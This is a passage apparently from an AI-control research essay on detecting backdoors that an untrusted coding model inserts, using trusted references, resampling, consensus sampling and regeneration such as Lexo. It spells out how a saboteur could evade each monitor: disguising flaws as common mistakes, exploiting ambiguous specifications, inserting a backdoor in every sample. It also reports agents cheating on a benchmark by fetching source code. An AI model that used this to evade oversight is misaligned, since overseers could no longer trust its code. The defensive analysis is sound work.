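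This kind of sabotage limits the attacker to mistakes that the trusted model is likely to make. Such a mistake would be hard to turn into a login bypass, but it could be enough to make a safety system unreliable or to slow down a research project with wrong results.

A saboteur can also exploit an unclear task description. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which gave different answers in borderline cases, and programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. Such ambiguity leads to false alarms because an honest author may choose either interpretation. It also lets a dishonest author choose the more harmful one, and a judge may then dismiss the disagreement as a misunderstanding.

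Both references may also rest on the same misreading of an unclear sentence in the description, and so outvote a correct suspect program. A clearer description helps, but adding references doesn't. For example, the shop could state its rounding rule in one line before either model starts work.

### How often honest programs cause an alarm

Let p be the chance that an honestly written program contains a mistake that the tests would expose, and let q be the same chance for the reference. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the two programs is wrong is:

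```
1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)
```

| Delivered program wrong (p) | Reference wrong (q) | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |

The reference can easily affect the result more than the delivered program does. In the third row, the delivered program is quite reliable, but the monitor would investigate nearly a quarter of clean programs, mainly because of errors in the references.

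If authors tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one program is wrong is lower than the formula gives. Shared mistakes also lower the false alarm rate because the programs may agree on the wrong answer, which raises no alarm. But an unclear description can make two reasonable programs disagree, and the formula leaves this out.

Ron and colleagues' results suggest how high the rate can go on a difficult task. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, 21 failed at least once in the next million. A random pair of the 48 would have a 69% chance of including at least one program with a mistake. By their figures, at least 58% of all pairs would disagree on some test.

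That is far too many for a monitor that rejects a program after any disagreement. It is more tolerable if somebody investigates each cause, because one mistake in geometry can account for hundreds of disagreements. If the delivered program contains an honest mistake rather than a backdoor, the false alarm has still found a bug worth fixing. If the reference is wrong, the trusted model can correct it and the tool can repeat the tests.

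### What a weaker trusted model can check

The method works only for tasks that the trusted model can do. In Li and colleagues' experiment on seven tasks from a programming contest for beginners, their system found valid failing tests in 67% of its runs on the three easiest tasks and about 22% of its runs on the other four.

Stronger models also did better than weaker ones on the interceptor program. Claude Code, which ran Anthropic's models, produced an acceptable version in 13 of 15 attempts. OpenCode, which Ron and colleagues used with Qwen and Gemma models, did so in 10 of 18. These models date from early 2026 or before. Newer trusted models would probably do better, but people will also give newer untrusted models harder work.

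Most of the failures were at least obvious. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 didn't deliver the required program, five crashed immediately, and only four ran and gave wrong answers. When a reference fails obviously, it's clear that the monitor has no check on the suspect program. A subtly wrong reference is worse because it causes false alarms that waste reviewers' time.

A weaker model can check programs it couldn't write well enough for real use, because the reference version it compares them with can be slow. Suppose an untrusted model writes a fast program for planning delivery routes. A trusted model may not be able to write one as fast, but it could write one that tries every route between eight addresses and picks the shortest. The monitor could then compare the two programs on small cases. This comparison would miss a backdoor that activates only with fifty addresses.

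The monitor can also request a reference version of only the most sensitive functions, such as those that check passwords or calculate payments. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate everything and thought duplicating the critical parts was more realistic. Their student programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and they warned that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between parts.

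A saboteur could hide a backdoor in those connections. The discount function might be clean, while the code that calls it replaces the total with $1 whenever `K7Q4Z` places an order. Testing the function alone would not reveal this. To catch it, the trusted model would have to write a second version of the whole ordering system, or at least of every part that can change the price.

A company may use an untrusted model for the hardest tasks because no trusted model can do them. The monitor then has no full reference to compare the code against and may be able to check only the simpler parts. The untrusted model could write a second version, but that version might contain the same backdoor.

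## What does asking for the same code again reveal?

When no trusted model can write a reference, a monitor can still resample by asking the untrusted model for the same code several times. How well this works depends mostly on how often the model inserts the backdoor.

### The odd one out and the line that keeps coming back

Suppose a monitor asks for the shop's discount function five times, and only one version checks whether the customer is `K7Q4Z`. A reviewer comparing the versions can see at once which lines need explaining.

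Now suppose the model almost always inserts the check. The five versions have different variable names and arrange the steps differently, but all contain `K7Q4Z`, so looking for differences doesn't reveal the backdoor. The repetition reveals it, because the shop's request never mentions that code and an honest author would not produce the same five characters five times by chance.

A monitor can't flag every rare line or every recurring one. Most rare lines are harmless variations, such as a different way of rounding, and most recurring lines are ones the task requires, such as the comparison with $100. In both cases, someone has to check whether the request explains the line.

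### How often every sample contains the backdoor

Let p be the chance that the model inserts a backdoor in any one sample, and let k be the number of samples. If the samples are independent, then:

```
chance that all k samples are backdoored = p^k
chance that all k samples are clean      = (1 − p)^k
```

In the remaining cases the monitor has some of each to compare. The table gives the results for five samples.

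| Chance per sample (p) | All clean | Some of each | All backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 41.0% | 59.0% |

The chance that all five samples contain the backdoor is 0.00001 at p = 0.1 and 0.59 at p = 0.9. The high share of all-clean results in the upper rows isn't a weakness, because those samples contain nothing to find. The more important case is when the version the model delivered first has a backdoor. The chance that the other four all share it is then 0.0001 at p = 0.1 and 0.66 at p = 0.9.

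When p is high, a monitor needs many samples to be likely to get a clean one. At p = 0.9, it would need 44 to bring the chance that all of them are backdoored below 1%. If the model always inserts the backdoor, resampling will never produce a clean version. A model that can predict that its code will be resampled therefore has a reason to insert the backdoor every time. The monitor would then have only the recurring line to look for.

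### Why the samples may not be independent

The formula can be badly wrong if p varies from task to task. Suppose a model puts a backdoor in every function that handles payments and in nothing else, and one request in ten is for such a function. Averaged over all requests, p is 0.1. But all five samples for a request come from the same prompt, which determines whether they are backdoored, so the chance that all five are backdoored for a randomly chosen request is also 0.1. That is 10,000 times what the formula gives.

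A model could also coordinate its samples without communication between them. It only has to decide whether to insert a backdoor based on something that stays the same each time, such as whether the function's name has an even number of letters.

Repeated answers can also match for more mundane reasons. An agent that can see its previous version in the project folder may copy from it. A monitor may also reuse the random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices, and get nearly the same answer back. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports no detectable pattern in which test questions a model got right together when it drew each answer independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. The study compared answers to different questions, not repeated answers to one, but it supports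 using a new seed and a new session for each sample.

The samples also have to vary enough to be worth comparing. Valentin and colleagues tested GPT-4o at several settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. On one set of tasks, disagreement among ten programs exposed 54% of the tasks with errors at a temperature of 0.2 and 81% at a temperature of 1.

### Programs to compare, but no input

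Resampling gives a monitor several programs, but it doesn't say which input will make them behave differently. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, give a simple formula for this. If two programs differ on a share δ of all inputs, the chance that m random tests miss the difference is:

```
(1 − δ)^m
```

An ordinary bug that affects 5% of orders would escape 100 random tests only 0.6% of the time. The check for `K7Q4Z` affects about one order in 60 million, so it would escape a thousand tests more than 99.99% of the time. A monitor that compares samples by running them therefore has to find the rare input that triggers the backdoor, just like one that compares a program with a trusted reference.

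Comparing the text of the samples can narrow the search, because a fixed string that appears in only one sample is an obvious input to try first.

The shop could also keep all five versions, run them on every real order and charge the price that most of them agree on. The attacker then supplies the trigger by using it. At p = 0.1, the chance that three or more of the five are backdoored is 0.9%, so the clean versions would nearly always outvote the backdoored ones. At p = 0.9, the backdoored versions would win more than 99% of the time if they shared the same trigger. However, running all five versions takes about five times as much computation, and the method is hard to use for code that acts instead of returning an answer, since five versions of a payment function could charge the same card five times.

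### How much voting gains when the mistakes are honest

Voting works less well when the versions share mistakes, as the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students and by Ron and colleagues' coding agents did. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting, and whether it matters if all the versions come from one model.

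The researchers had twelve models try to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples for each combination. They discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem.

If two programs fail independently, the expected number of tests that both fail is the product of their failure counts divided by the number of tests. For example, two programs that each fail three tests out of ten should share 0.9 failures on average. About 66% of pairs of real programs shared significantly more failures than expected, and about 72% did on the edge cases.

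Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes, counting a group as correct only if the majority passed every test for a problem. Reliability, the average share of correct groups, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The table shows how much of the gain expected if the programs failed independently was achieved by voting.

| Group | Three versions | Five versions |
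|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All versions from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Versions from at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the style of the prompt made little difference, so rewording a request is a poor substitute for using another model. Even failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem about values arranged on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of considering the grid's overall size and ignoring how the values were arranged.

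The models included GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku but none of the largest systems. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is unclear whether those mistakes would be more independent. In this study, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found instead that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

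#### What carries over to deliberate backdoors

These figures are almost no help in estimating how often a deliberate backdoor would recur. No model writes `K7Q4Z` by mistake. How often it recurs depends on the model's goals or on what someone trained it to do, so the chance could be 0% on one task and 100% on the next.

The study shows that agreement among five samples from one model is weak evidence that they are correct. A flaw disguised as a common mistake is hard to catch this way, as it is when comparing code with a trusted reference, because no version will look odd to a reviewer and any repetition of the flaw won't seem suspicious.

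Shared mistakes also mean fewer false alarms, as they do with a reference, which makes a backdoor in just one sample easier to notice.

### Finding wrong code from disagreement

Researchers have mostly used resampling to find accidental errors. Ravuri and Amarasinghe collected 100 programs for each task, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku, and had GPT-4o propose test inputs. They grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every input. If the largest group was big enough, their system returned any program from it. Otherwise, it gave no answer.

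On a set of contest problems, this reduced the error rate from about 65% to 2%, but the system answered only 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. Most of the remaining wrong answers came from misread instructions and unsuitable algorithms, which many samples shared. On an easier set of tasks, four wrong programs passed the threshold, all because the model misunderstood the description. Adding one clarifying sentence to each description fixed all four.

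This system would do little to stop a backdoor triggered by a hidden customer code. The tests almost certainly wouldn't include that code, so backdoored and clean programs would end up in the same group. The system would return one of them, and the chance that it had a backdoor would still be about p, even after 100 samples.

In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) also consider how much the samples disagree. To score a delivered program, they take each group of samples that behaves differently from it, multiply the group's share of the samples by the share of test inputs on which the group and the program differ, and add up the results. (Crashes count slightly differently.) On contest problems, a wrong program scored higher than a right one 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.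 On more realistic tasks, whose programs can have several valid outputs, the figure fell to 67%.

A score like this suits accidental bugs much better than backdoors. Suppose the delivered discount function is backdoored, nine other samples are clean, and one of ten test orders contains `K7Q4Z`. The score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.9 if the function had been wrong on every order. A monitor looking for backdoors should investigate any difference that the request doesn't explain, however few inputs it affects.

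Another way to group samples is to have a language model judge whether two programs do the same thing. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that this method predicted correctness best in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A model that reads the code could detect a check for a secret customer even if no one knows which input triggers it, but it could also miss the check or dismiss it as harmless, as other AI reviewers have done.

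### Searching for text that recurs

In *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, Borana, Liang and colleagues (2025) look for the opposite signal. Their tool, FreqRank, is for models that have been poisoned to insert malicious text into their answers when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Here the trigger acts on the model while it writes, not on the finished program.

They made three poisoned models each from CodeLlama, CodeGemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash: one to complete code, one to write it and one to summarize it. When a prompt contained `###peramaull`, the models were supposed to add the line `benign = 1/0` to code, or a fixed sentence to summaries. CodeLlama and CodeGemma learned this from training data that was 6% malicious, while Gemini received it as a hidden instruction. The models did it for 86.6% of prompts with the phrase and 4.1% of prompts without it, so the same model could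 have a high or a low p, depending on the prompt.

FreqRank takes a suspicious prompt and makes ten variants by inserting different pieces of code or text. This changes most of the model's answer, but the malicious text tends to stay. The tool collects strings that recur across the answers, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how many answers contain them. Requiring a string to appear in every answer would usually miss the malicious text, because if each answer has an 86.6% chance of containing it, all ten will contain it only about 24% of the time.

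The malicious text ranked first for 69% of the prompts and in the top five for 98%. Ranking by length alone put it first only 33% of the time. Using more variants raised the top-five rate, from 80.8% with three to 98.3% with ten.

Once a reviewer has identified the malicious text, FreqRank can apply the same ranking to the prompts that produced it to look for the secret phrase. Some of these may be clean prompts that produced the malicious text anyway, which Borana and colleagues call false positives. Four prompts were typically enough to find the phrase even when half were false positives.

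This differs from a monitor's false alarm rate, which Borana and colleagues do not report. A clean model's answers also share strings, so FreqRank would produce a ranked list for it too, and someone would have to decide that nothing on the list was malicious. An automatic version tests the top three strings by finding a possible trigger for each, inserting it into new prompts and checking whether the string reappears. That should remove many false alarms, but without results on clean models it is hard to know how many.

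The 98% figure is also probably too optimistic for a model that hides its backdoors well. The poisoned models inserted the same conspicuous text each time, but a more capable model could choose a new password for every sample, leaving no long repeated string to find. Borana and colleagues also acknowledge that FreqRank may miss a backdoor that works by leaving something out, such as a line that checks the user's permission.

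### Consensus sampling

If several models are available, a monitor can check how likely the other models would have been to write the same code. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that at least s of the models are safe, but no one has to know which ones.

In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and has it write a candidate answer. It then calculates the probability that each model would have produced exactly that text, and accepts the candidate with this chance:

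```
average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities
```

If it rejects the candidate, it tries again, up to R rounds. If every round fails, it abstains. In the following invented example, two of the three models are safe, and model A wrote all three candidates.

| Candidate | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
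| Clean but unusual function | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Function with a secret code | 10% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 33 million |

Kalai and colleagues prove that their algorithm's chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. For example, if two of three models each write a backdoor once in a million answers and R is 10, the algorithm will return a backdoor at most once in 100,000 answers, whatever the third model does. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to find the trigger or define what counts as a backdoor.

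The guarantee doesn't apply to samples from a single untrusted model, because none of the "models" would then be safe. It also covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk grows with repeated use.

The main practical problem is that the algorithm often abstains unless the safe models overlap, meaning that they assign substantial probability to the same texts. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, it abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 12% with twenty. But two safe models writing the same long program will use different names, comments and layouts, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. For anything longer than a short function, the algorithm might almost never return an answer.

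*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports simulations in which consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time, or 83% when the unsafe models colluded. It also proposes a variant that always returns an answer, but in the same simulations 17% of the variant's answers came from unsafe models, or 32% with collusion. For code that might contain a backdoor, getting no answer seems better than taking that risk.

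### The cost of more samples

Generating five samples costs about five times as much as generating one, but this hardly matters for short functions. Valentin and colleagues paid 87 cents to generate one GPT-4o program for each of 426 tasks and $4.40 to generate five for each, or about a cent per task. In a study by He and colleagues, generating and comparing three programs took about two seconds per task, and the resulting score was nearly as accurate as with ten. If an agent works on a feature for hours, four extra attempts cost far more, and the attempts may be so different that comparing them takes longer than reviewing one.

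Resampling can also discard correct programs. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's experiment on contest problems, at least one of the 100 programs was right for 69% of the tasks, but the largest group was right for only 51%. Choosing the largest group would therefore have discarded a correct solution in favour of a more common mistake in 18% of the tasks. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the best pair of models was also slightly less reliable (0.97) than the best single model (0.98).

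Kalai and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, because a lone model with a brilliant solution could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that became a US standard and, they say, looked like the most elegant option at the time. It was later found to contain a National Security Agency backdoor. A monitor can keep some unusual solutions, but each one needs a separate check, and the most original code will usually take the longest to review.

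## Can a trusted model rewrite the code so that the backdoor disappears?

A trusted model can often remove a backdoor by rewriting the code if the program is small and the backdoor does something other than change the program's results. Unlike resampling, rewriting can work even if the untrusted model inserts the same backdoor every time. Nobody has to find the trigger first or suspect a backdoor.

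### Three ways to rewrite a program

A trusted model could rewrite the shop's discount function, which contains the secret customer code `K7Q4Z`, in three ways. It could edit only the lines that look suspicious, which researchers call trusted editing. It could read the whole function and write a new one. Or it could write a new one from examples of what the function does, without seeing the code, which is called regeneration.

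| Method | What the trusted model works from | How the backdoor could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Editing suspicious lines | The code | The model doesn't notice the lines, or thinks they are a feature |
| Rewriting the whole program | The code | The model copies the lines into the new version |
| Regenerating from behaviour | Inputs and outputs | An example activates the backdoor, and the output shows its effect |

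Editing preserves the most working code, but it removes only what the model notices, so it fails in the same ways as reading.

Rewriting the whole function can remove a backdoor that the model didn't notice, because the shop didn't ask for a line about `K7Q4Z`. However, a model that can see the old code tends to reproduce it, as ChatGPT did with most of the bugs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

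A monitor can also use the rewrite to detect backdoors. If the trusted model's version lacks the check for `K7Q4Z`, comparing it with the original reveals the missing lines, and the monitor can check whether they have a legitimate purpose. If every difference has a good explanation, the project can keep the original, which may well be the better program. The size of the difference is a poor sign of a backdoor, because a model that rewrites a function will also rename variables and fix accidental bugs. The experiments below measure only how well rewriting removes backdoors, so they don't show how many this comparison would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

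### The event-stream attack

Event-stream is a JavaScript library for processing streams of data, with more than three million downloads a week. In 2018 an attacker made it depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, which contained code for stealing Bitcoin.

The theft code ran only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, on certain platforms, and only when the wallet was connected to the live Bitcoin network. It loaded the user's credentials, sent them to a remote server, and returned the correct result to the calling program. A developer who tested the package anywhere else would have seen it work normally. Scanning the code didn't help either, because the payload stayed encrypted until it ran.

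Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Lexo*, use this attack to demonstrate a system that regenerates small software components.

### How Lexo builds a replacement

Lexo first has a language model read the component's source code and write ordinary and unusual inputs for it. Lexo then runs the component on these inputs in an isolated environment and records which lines run. If some lines never run, the model writes more inputs, for up to three rounds. For flatmap-stream, this produced 13 inputs that ran 74% of the code without activating the theft. Lexo continues even if coverage is incomplete, because malicious code that activates only in a particular environment usually won't run in a test.

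For each input, Lexo records the value the component returns or the error it raises. For a function that adds two numbers, one example would be `f(3, 4) = 7`. Lexo drops very long examples so that they don't fill the model's context window.

Another instance of the model then receives the examples, without the source code, and describes in ordinary words an algorithm that would produce them. The model writes new code from this description, the examples and the component's name. Lexo runs the new code on every example and sends any mistakes back for correction, up to three times. Finally, it runs the original developers' tests, if there are any, and reports failure unless the new code passes them all.

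The new flatmap-stream matched all 13 examples, passed all five of event-stream's tests and contained no malicious code. The whole process took a little over ten minutes and cost about ten cents.

### Why hidden side effects don't get through

Sending a user's credentials to an attacker doesn't change what flatmap-stream returns. Even if one of the 13 inputs had activated the theft, the recorded example would have looked the same, so the model writing the replacement would have had no information about it. Reproducing these simple results also doesn't require a network connection, so the model is unlikely to add one.

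Lexo deletes any comments that the first model attaches to the inputs it chooses, since a comment could describe the malicious behaviour to the model that writes the new code. The barrier still isn't perfect, because the first model has read the attacker's code and its chosen inputs can contain text and small functions. Lamprou and colleagues assume that the first model is trustworthy.

Regeneration should work particularly well against triggers that testing can't find. The command that activates the XZ Utils backdoor needs the attacker's signature, so it could not end up among the examples by accident.

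### Results on malicious components

Lamprou and colleagues report that Lexo removed all ten of the attacks they tried, and they describe nine cases. One, left-pad, contained no malicious code. Its author withdrew it from the public package registry, which broke many dependent projects, and Lexo wrote a working substitute. The other eight had malicious code, though the researchers built at least two of these themselves.

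One of the real attacks was on ctx, a Python package that makes dictionaries easier to use. The attacker had added a function that sent all the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to a remote server. Lexo's version keeps the function's name but does nothing. In strong-password, a Ruby library that measures how hard a password is to guess, the malicious function downloaded and ran a script on production servers. Lexo's version returns an empty value.

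Eight successes are encouraging but don't establish a recall of 100%. A method that worked 75% of the time would still succeed on all eight attacks about 10% of the time. All eight attacks also relied on side effects, such as reading files or contacting a server, which Lexo is designed to remove.

#### What happened when the model saw the source

To test whether Lexo's full process was necessary, Lamprou and colleagues gave the malicious components directly to GPT-5 mini, the model Lexo used, and told it to remove the malicious code and keep everything else working.

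This was enough for some simple components, such as string-compare, which gave an attacker access to the server's files when it received a secret string. GPT-5 mini copied only the legitimate code, and its version passed the developers' tests.

When GPT-5 mini rewrote a function that adds padding to text, it kept malicious code that downloaded more code from a web address and ran it. The model treated the download as harmless. Downloading is common, but a function that adds spaces has no obvious need for it. The model also failed when the malicious code was in a compiled module and only the interface was in JavaScript, because the interface didn't show what the module did. Models also kept malicious code that somebody had disguised as legitimate.

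Lexo removed the backdoor in all of these cases. It used the same model, so the difference must come from hiding the source code from the part of the system that writes the replacement. Where GPT-5 mini succeeded, however, a direct rewrite was simpler and worked just as well.

### Backdoors that the examples teach

Lexo's protection depends on the backdoor being absent from the examples, and the discount function shows how this can go wrong. The model that writes the inputs can read the function and is trying to make every line run. It will probably notice the comparison with `K7Q4Z` and include an order from that customer. Lexo would then record something like this:

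```
price(50,  "B3M8T") = 50
price(200, "B3M8T") = 180
price(200, "K7Q4Z") = 20
```

The new function has to match every example, so it will also charge this customer a tenth of the price. Lexo would report success with full coverage. The hidden password in sudo could survive the same way, because its payload is also a wrong result. Using a more capable model to write the inputs makes the problem worse, because it is better at reaching the hidden branch.

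The secret string in string-compare was also visible in the code, so an input could have activated that backdoor. But its payload was file access, which the examples can't record.

A trigger can also be active by coincidence while Lexo records its examples. If a function gives wrong results only at certain hours and Lexo records during those hours, the replacement will give wrong results all day. Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that Lexo protects against changed results only if the trigger is inactive during recording.

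A monitor could reduce this risk by having the trusted model write inputs from the task description alone. Lexo can already work without source code when a component is available only in compiled form, using clues such as the names of functions and their arguments. A model that has never seen `K7Q4Z` is very unlikely to guess it. But the model will also miss legitimate special cases that the description doesn't mention, so the replacement may get them wrong.

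A reviewer could also compare the input-output examples with the request before the trusted model uses them. Lexo recorded an average of 32 examples per component, which is few enough to read, and a $200 order that costs $20 should stand out. The reviewer would then have an input that triggers the backdoor, as a result of trying to remove it.

### How many harmless components survive

A replacement is useful only if it does the original's job. Lamprou and colleagues applied Lexo to 147 harmless components, using four models in turn. They counted a replacement as correct if it matched all the examples and passed all the developers' tests. They also inspected the code by hand.

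| Model | Correct | Matched the examples but failed the tests | Didn't match the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |

How much usefulness is lost therefore depends heavily on the trusted model's ability. With Mistral 7B, a project would have to give up nearly all of its components or keep using the suspect originals, whereas it could replace 59% of its components with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, so a strong trusted model would probably do better today.

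GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini matched the examples about equally often, on 102 and 104 components. But 42% of GPT-4o's apparent successes then failed the developers' tests, compared with 17% of GPT-5 mini's. Anyone who regenerates code that an untrusted model has just written may have only tests written by that same model, and without good tests they wouldn't know which replacements were wrong.

Each replacement took about 31 minutes on average, with a range of 11 to 64 minutes, and cost less than ten cents.

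#### Which parts of Lexo matter

Lamprou and colleagues also removed parts of Lexo to see how many of the 147 components GPT-5 mini could still rebuild. Without the examples, the number fell from 86 to 27. The model could presumably still rebuild some well-known components from the name alone. Removing the names but keeping the examples made no difference. This suggests that the model didn't need the name to recognise a package, although examples from a function like `is-odd` make its purpose fairly obvious.

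Without the description in words, the number fell to 62. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, found a similar benefit when rebuilding whole programs. One agent ran the original program and wrote a specification, and another wrote the code from it. This raised the test pass rates of four models by 6.9% to 21.3% compared with a single agent that did both jobs at once.

The written description could also help with security, although neither experiment tested this. If the examples included the secret customer, the description would probably contain a sentence about charging `K7Q4Z` a tenth of the price, and a shop owner who can't read code could object to it.

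#### What Lexo can't attempt

The components were small, and several do only one thing, such as `is-odd`, which checks whether a number is odd. Lexo generally handles components of up to about 150 lines. It has an option to reject those that read files, use the network, check the time or return another function, because its examples can't represent what they do. This rules out most of the programs that people have actually backdoored, including file servers and sudo.

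A rejection can be a useful warning. If Lexo rejects a padding function because the function tried to contact a server, somebody should inspect it. But an attacker who knows that a project uses Lexo could hide the backdoor in a component that legitimately needs the network. Lexo would reject that component too, and the project would then have to run the original.

### Harp and its narrower domain

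Lexo's predecessor, Harp, also learns what a component does by running it, but does not use a language model (Vasilakis, Benetopoulos and colleagues, 2021, *Supply-Chain Vulnerability Elimination via Active Learning and Regeneration*). Harp expresses what it has learned as a program in a small language designed for one kind of task, such as processing text, and generates the replacement from that program.

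On a set of 17 components chosen for Harp, Harp correctly rebuilt 14 and Lexo five. Lexo had particular trouble with regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. The choice of components favours Harp, but the comparison comes from Lexo's developers, two of whom also worked on Harp.

The small language may also make Harp safer. If the language can't describe a network connection, Harp can't produce a replacement that opens one, whatever behavior it observes. With Lexo, the user has to trust a language model not to add anything.

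Harp's weakness is that an expert has to design a new language for each kind of task. Brown University's *Automating Protections Against Software Supply-Chain Threats* describes Harp as limited to certain kinds of computation and proposes using language models to overcome that limit. A project with many text-processing components could sensibly try Harp on those and Lexo on the rest.

### Regenerating only what a project uses

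Most projects use only a small part of each package they install. Singla and Davis (2026) therefore propose use-case-oriented regeneration, in which an AI agent replaces only the functions that a project calls. A project that uses five of a library's 300 functions gets its own version of those five and no longer installs the library.

In a test on nine popular JavaScript packages, each in 20 projects, an agent using Claude Opus found where each project called the package and wrote local replacements. It corrected them until the project's own tests and other checks passed, or until it could get no further. In 166 of the 180 cases, every check that had passed before still passed. Across all projects, 64,477 of 64,634 checks (99.8%) still passed.

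The replacements offered 93% fewer functions and other features for outside code to use than the original packages did. For lodash, a general-purpose library, the number fell from 306 to about 19. The agent failed most often with lodash, in four of its 20 projects, and never failed with nanoid, which generates random identifiers. Some replacements mishandled unusual cases, such as the ordering of pre-release version numbers. Others didn't work with a larger framework that expected the original package.

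The 92% success rate (166 of 180) is not directly comparable to Lexo's 59% because the tasks and models were different. Singla and Davis's agent was a stronger model, had to satisfy only one project at a time, and could see that project's tests while it worked.

The security benefit is less certain, because all nine packages were presumably clean. A backdoor in an unused part of a package would disappear with that part, but one in a function that the project uses might survive, because nothing in the experiment kept the agent from seeing the original code. An obvious next step would be to combine this approach with Lexo's examples, so that the agent regenerates only the functions a project needs, using only their recorded behaviour.

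Singla and Davis warn that the replacement won't automatically get later security fixes, so somebody has to watch the original package and decide which changes matter. But the replacement won't automatically get malicious updates either. A project with its own version of the few event-stream functions it needed would never have installed flatmap-stream.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Regenerating a complete program is much harder than regenerating a function. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 compiled programs with their documentation but no source code, and asked them to write programs that behave identically. The median program had 8,635 lines of code, and the benchmark checked each attempt with a median of 770 hidden tests.

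None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. GPT-5 mini, which did well inside Lexo, didn't reach that threshold on any program. The 200 programs included xz, the compression tool from XZ Utils. Regeneration might in principle be ideal for a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, but none of these models could fully rebuild xz.

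Agents do better with more time and money. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark described by O'Connell (2026), sets a similar task with 25 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The model rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. But no model solved any of the largest tasks, and one attempt at a large task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

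Both benchmarks use public programs, so the models may remember some of the original code. But developers have since released stronger models, and progress has been fast. The Decoder reports that the leading models from a year earlier would have solved only about 30% of the MirrorCode tasks. Regenerating a medium-sized program may soon be routine, if it isn't already.

Failed attempts in MirrorCode typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. That would be a good result for a first draft, but it isn't reliable enough to replace working code. If a rewritten payment system handled only 90% of cases correctly, its owner would probably go back to the original code, despite the possible backdoor.

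#### Keeping the agent away from the source

An agent that is supposed to work only from a program's behaviour may look for the source code instead. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with four models, giving them internet access but telling them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges concluded that the three stronger models had cheated on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the original code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain.

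In a benchmark, an agent that finds the program's source code only inflates its score. When the goal is to remove a backdoor, finding the source removes the main protection, because the agent can copy the backdoor from it. The agent should therefore have no internet access. It should also be able to run the suspect program but not read or decompile it, as in Yang and colleagues' main experiment.

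### What honest programs lose

A rewrite can drop anything that the examples or the specification don't cover. Lexo's replacements often missed unusual cases in functions that check a value's type. They also lacked optimisations. The original left-pad, for instance, stores short runs of padding for reuse, while Lexo's version builds them each time. This hardly mattered for such small components. The average slowdown was below 0.1%, the worst was 16.9%, and 41 replacements were faster than the originals. But the replacement for a program valued mainly for its speed, such as one that plans delivery routes, could be useless without the optimisations.

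When rebuilding a larger program, an agent may leave out whole features that it knew about. Chen and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. Early on, the agent, which used GPT-5.5, read a complete list of the program's groups of functions. It never mentioned six of the groups again and omitted them from its version, causing 126 tests to fail. A written specification would have kept the full list available to the agent as it worked.

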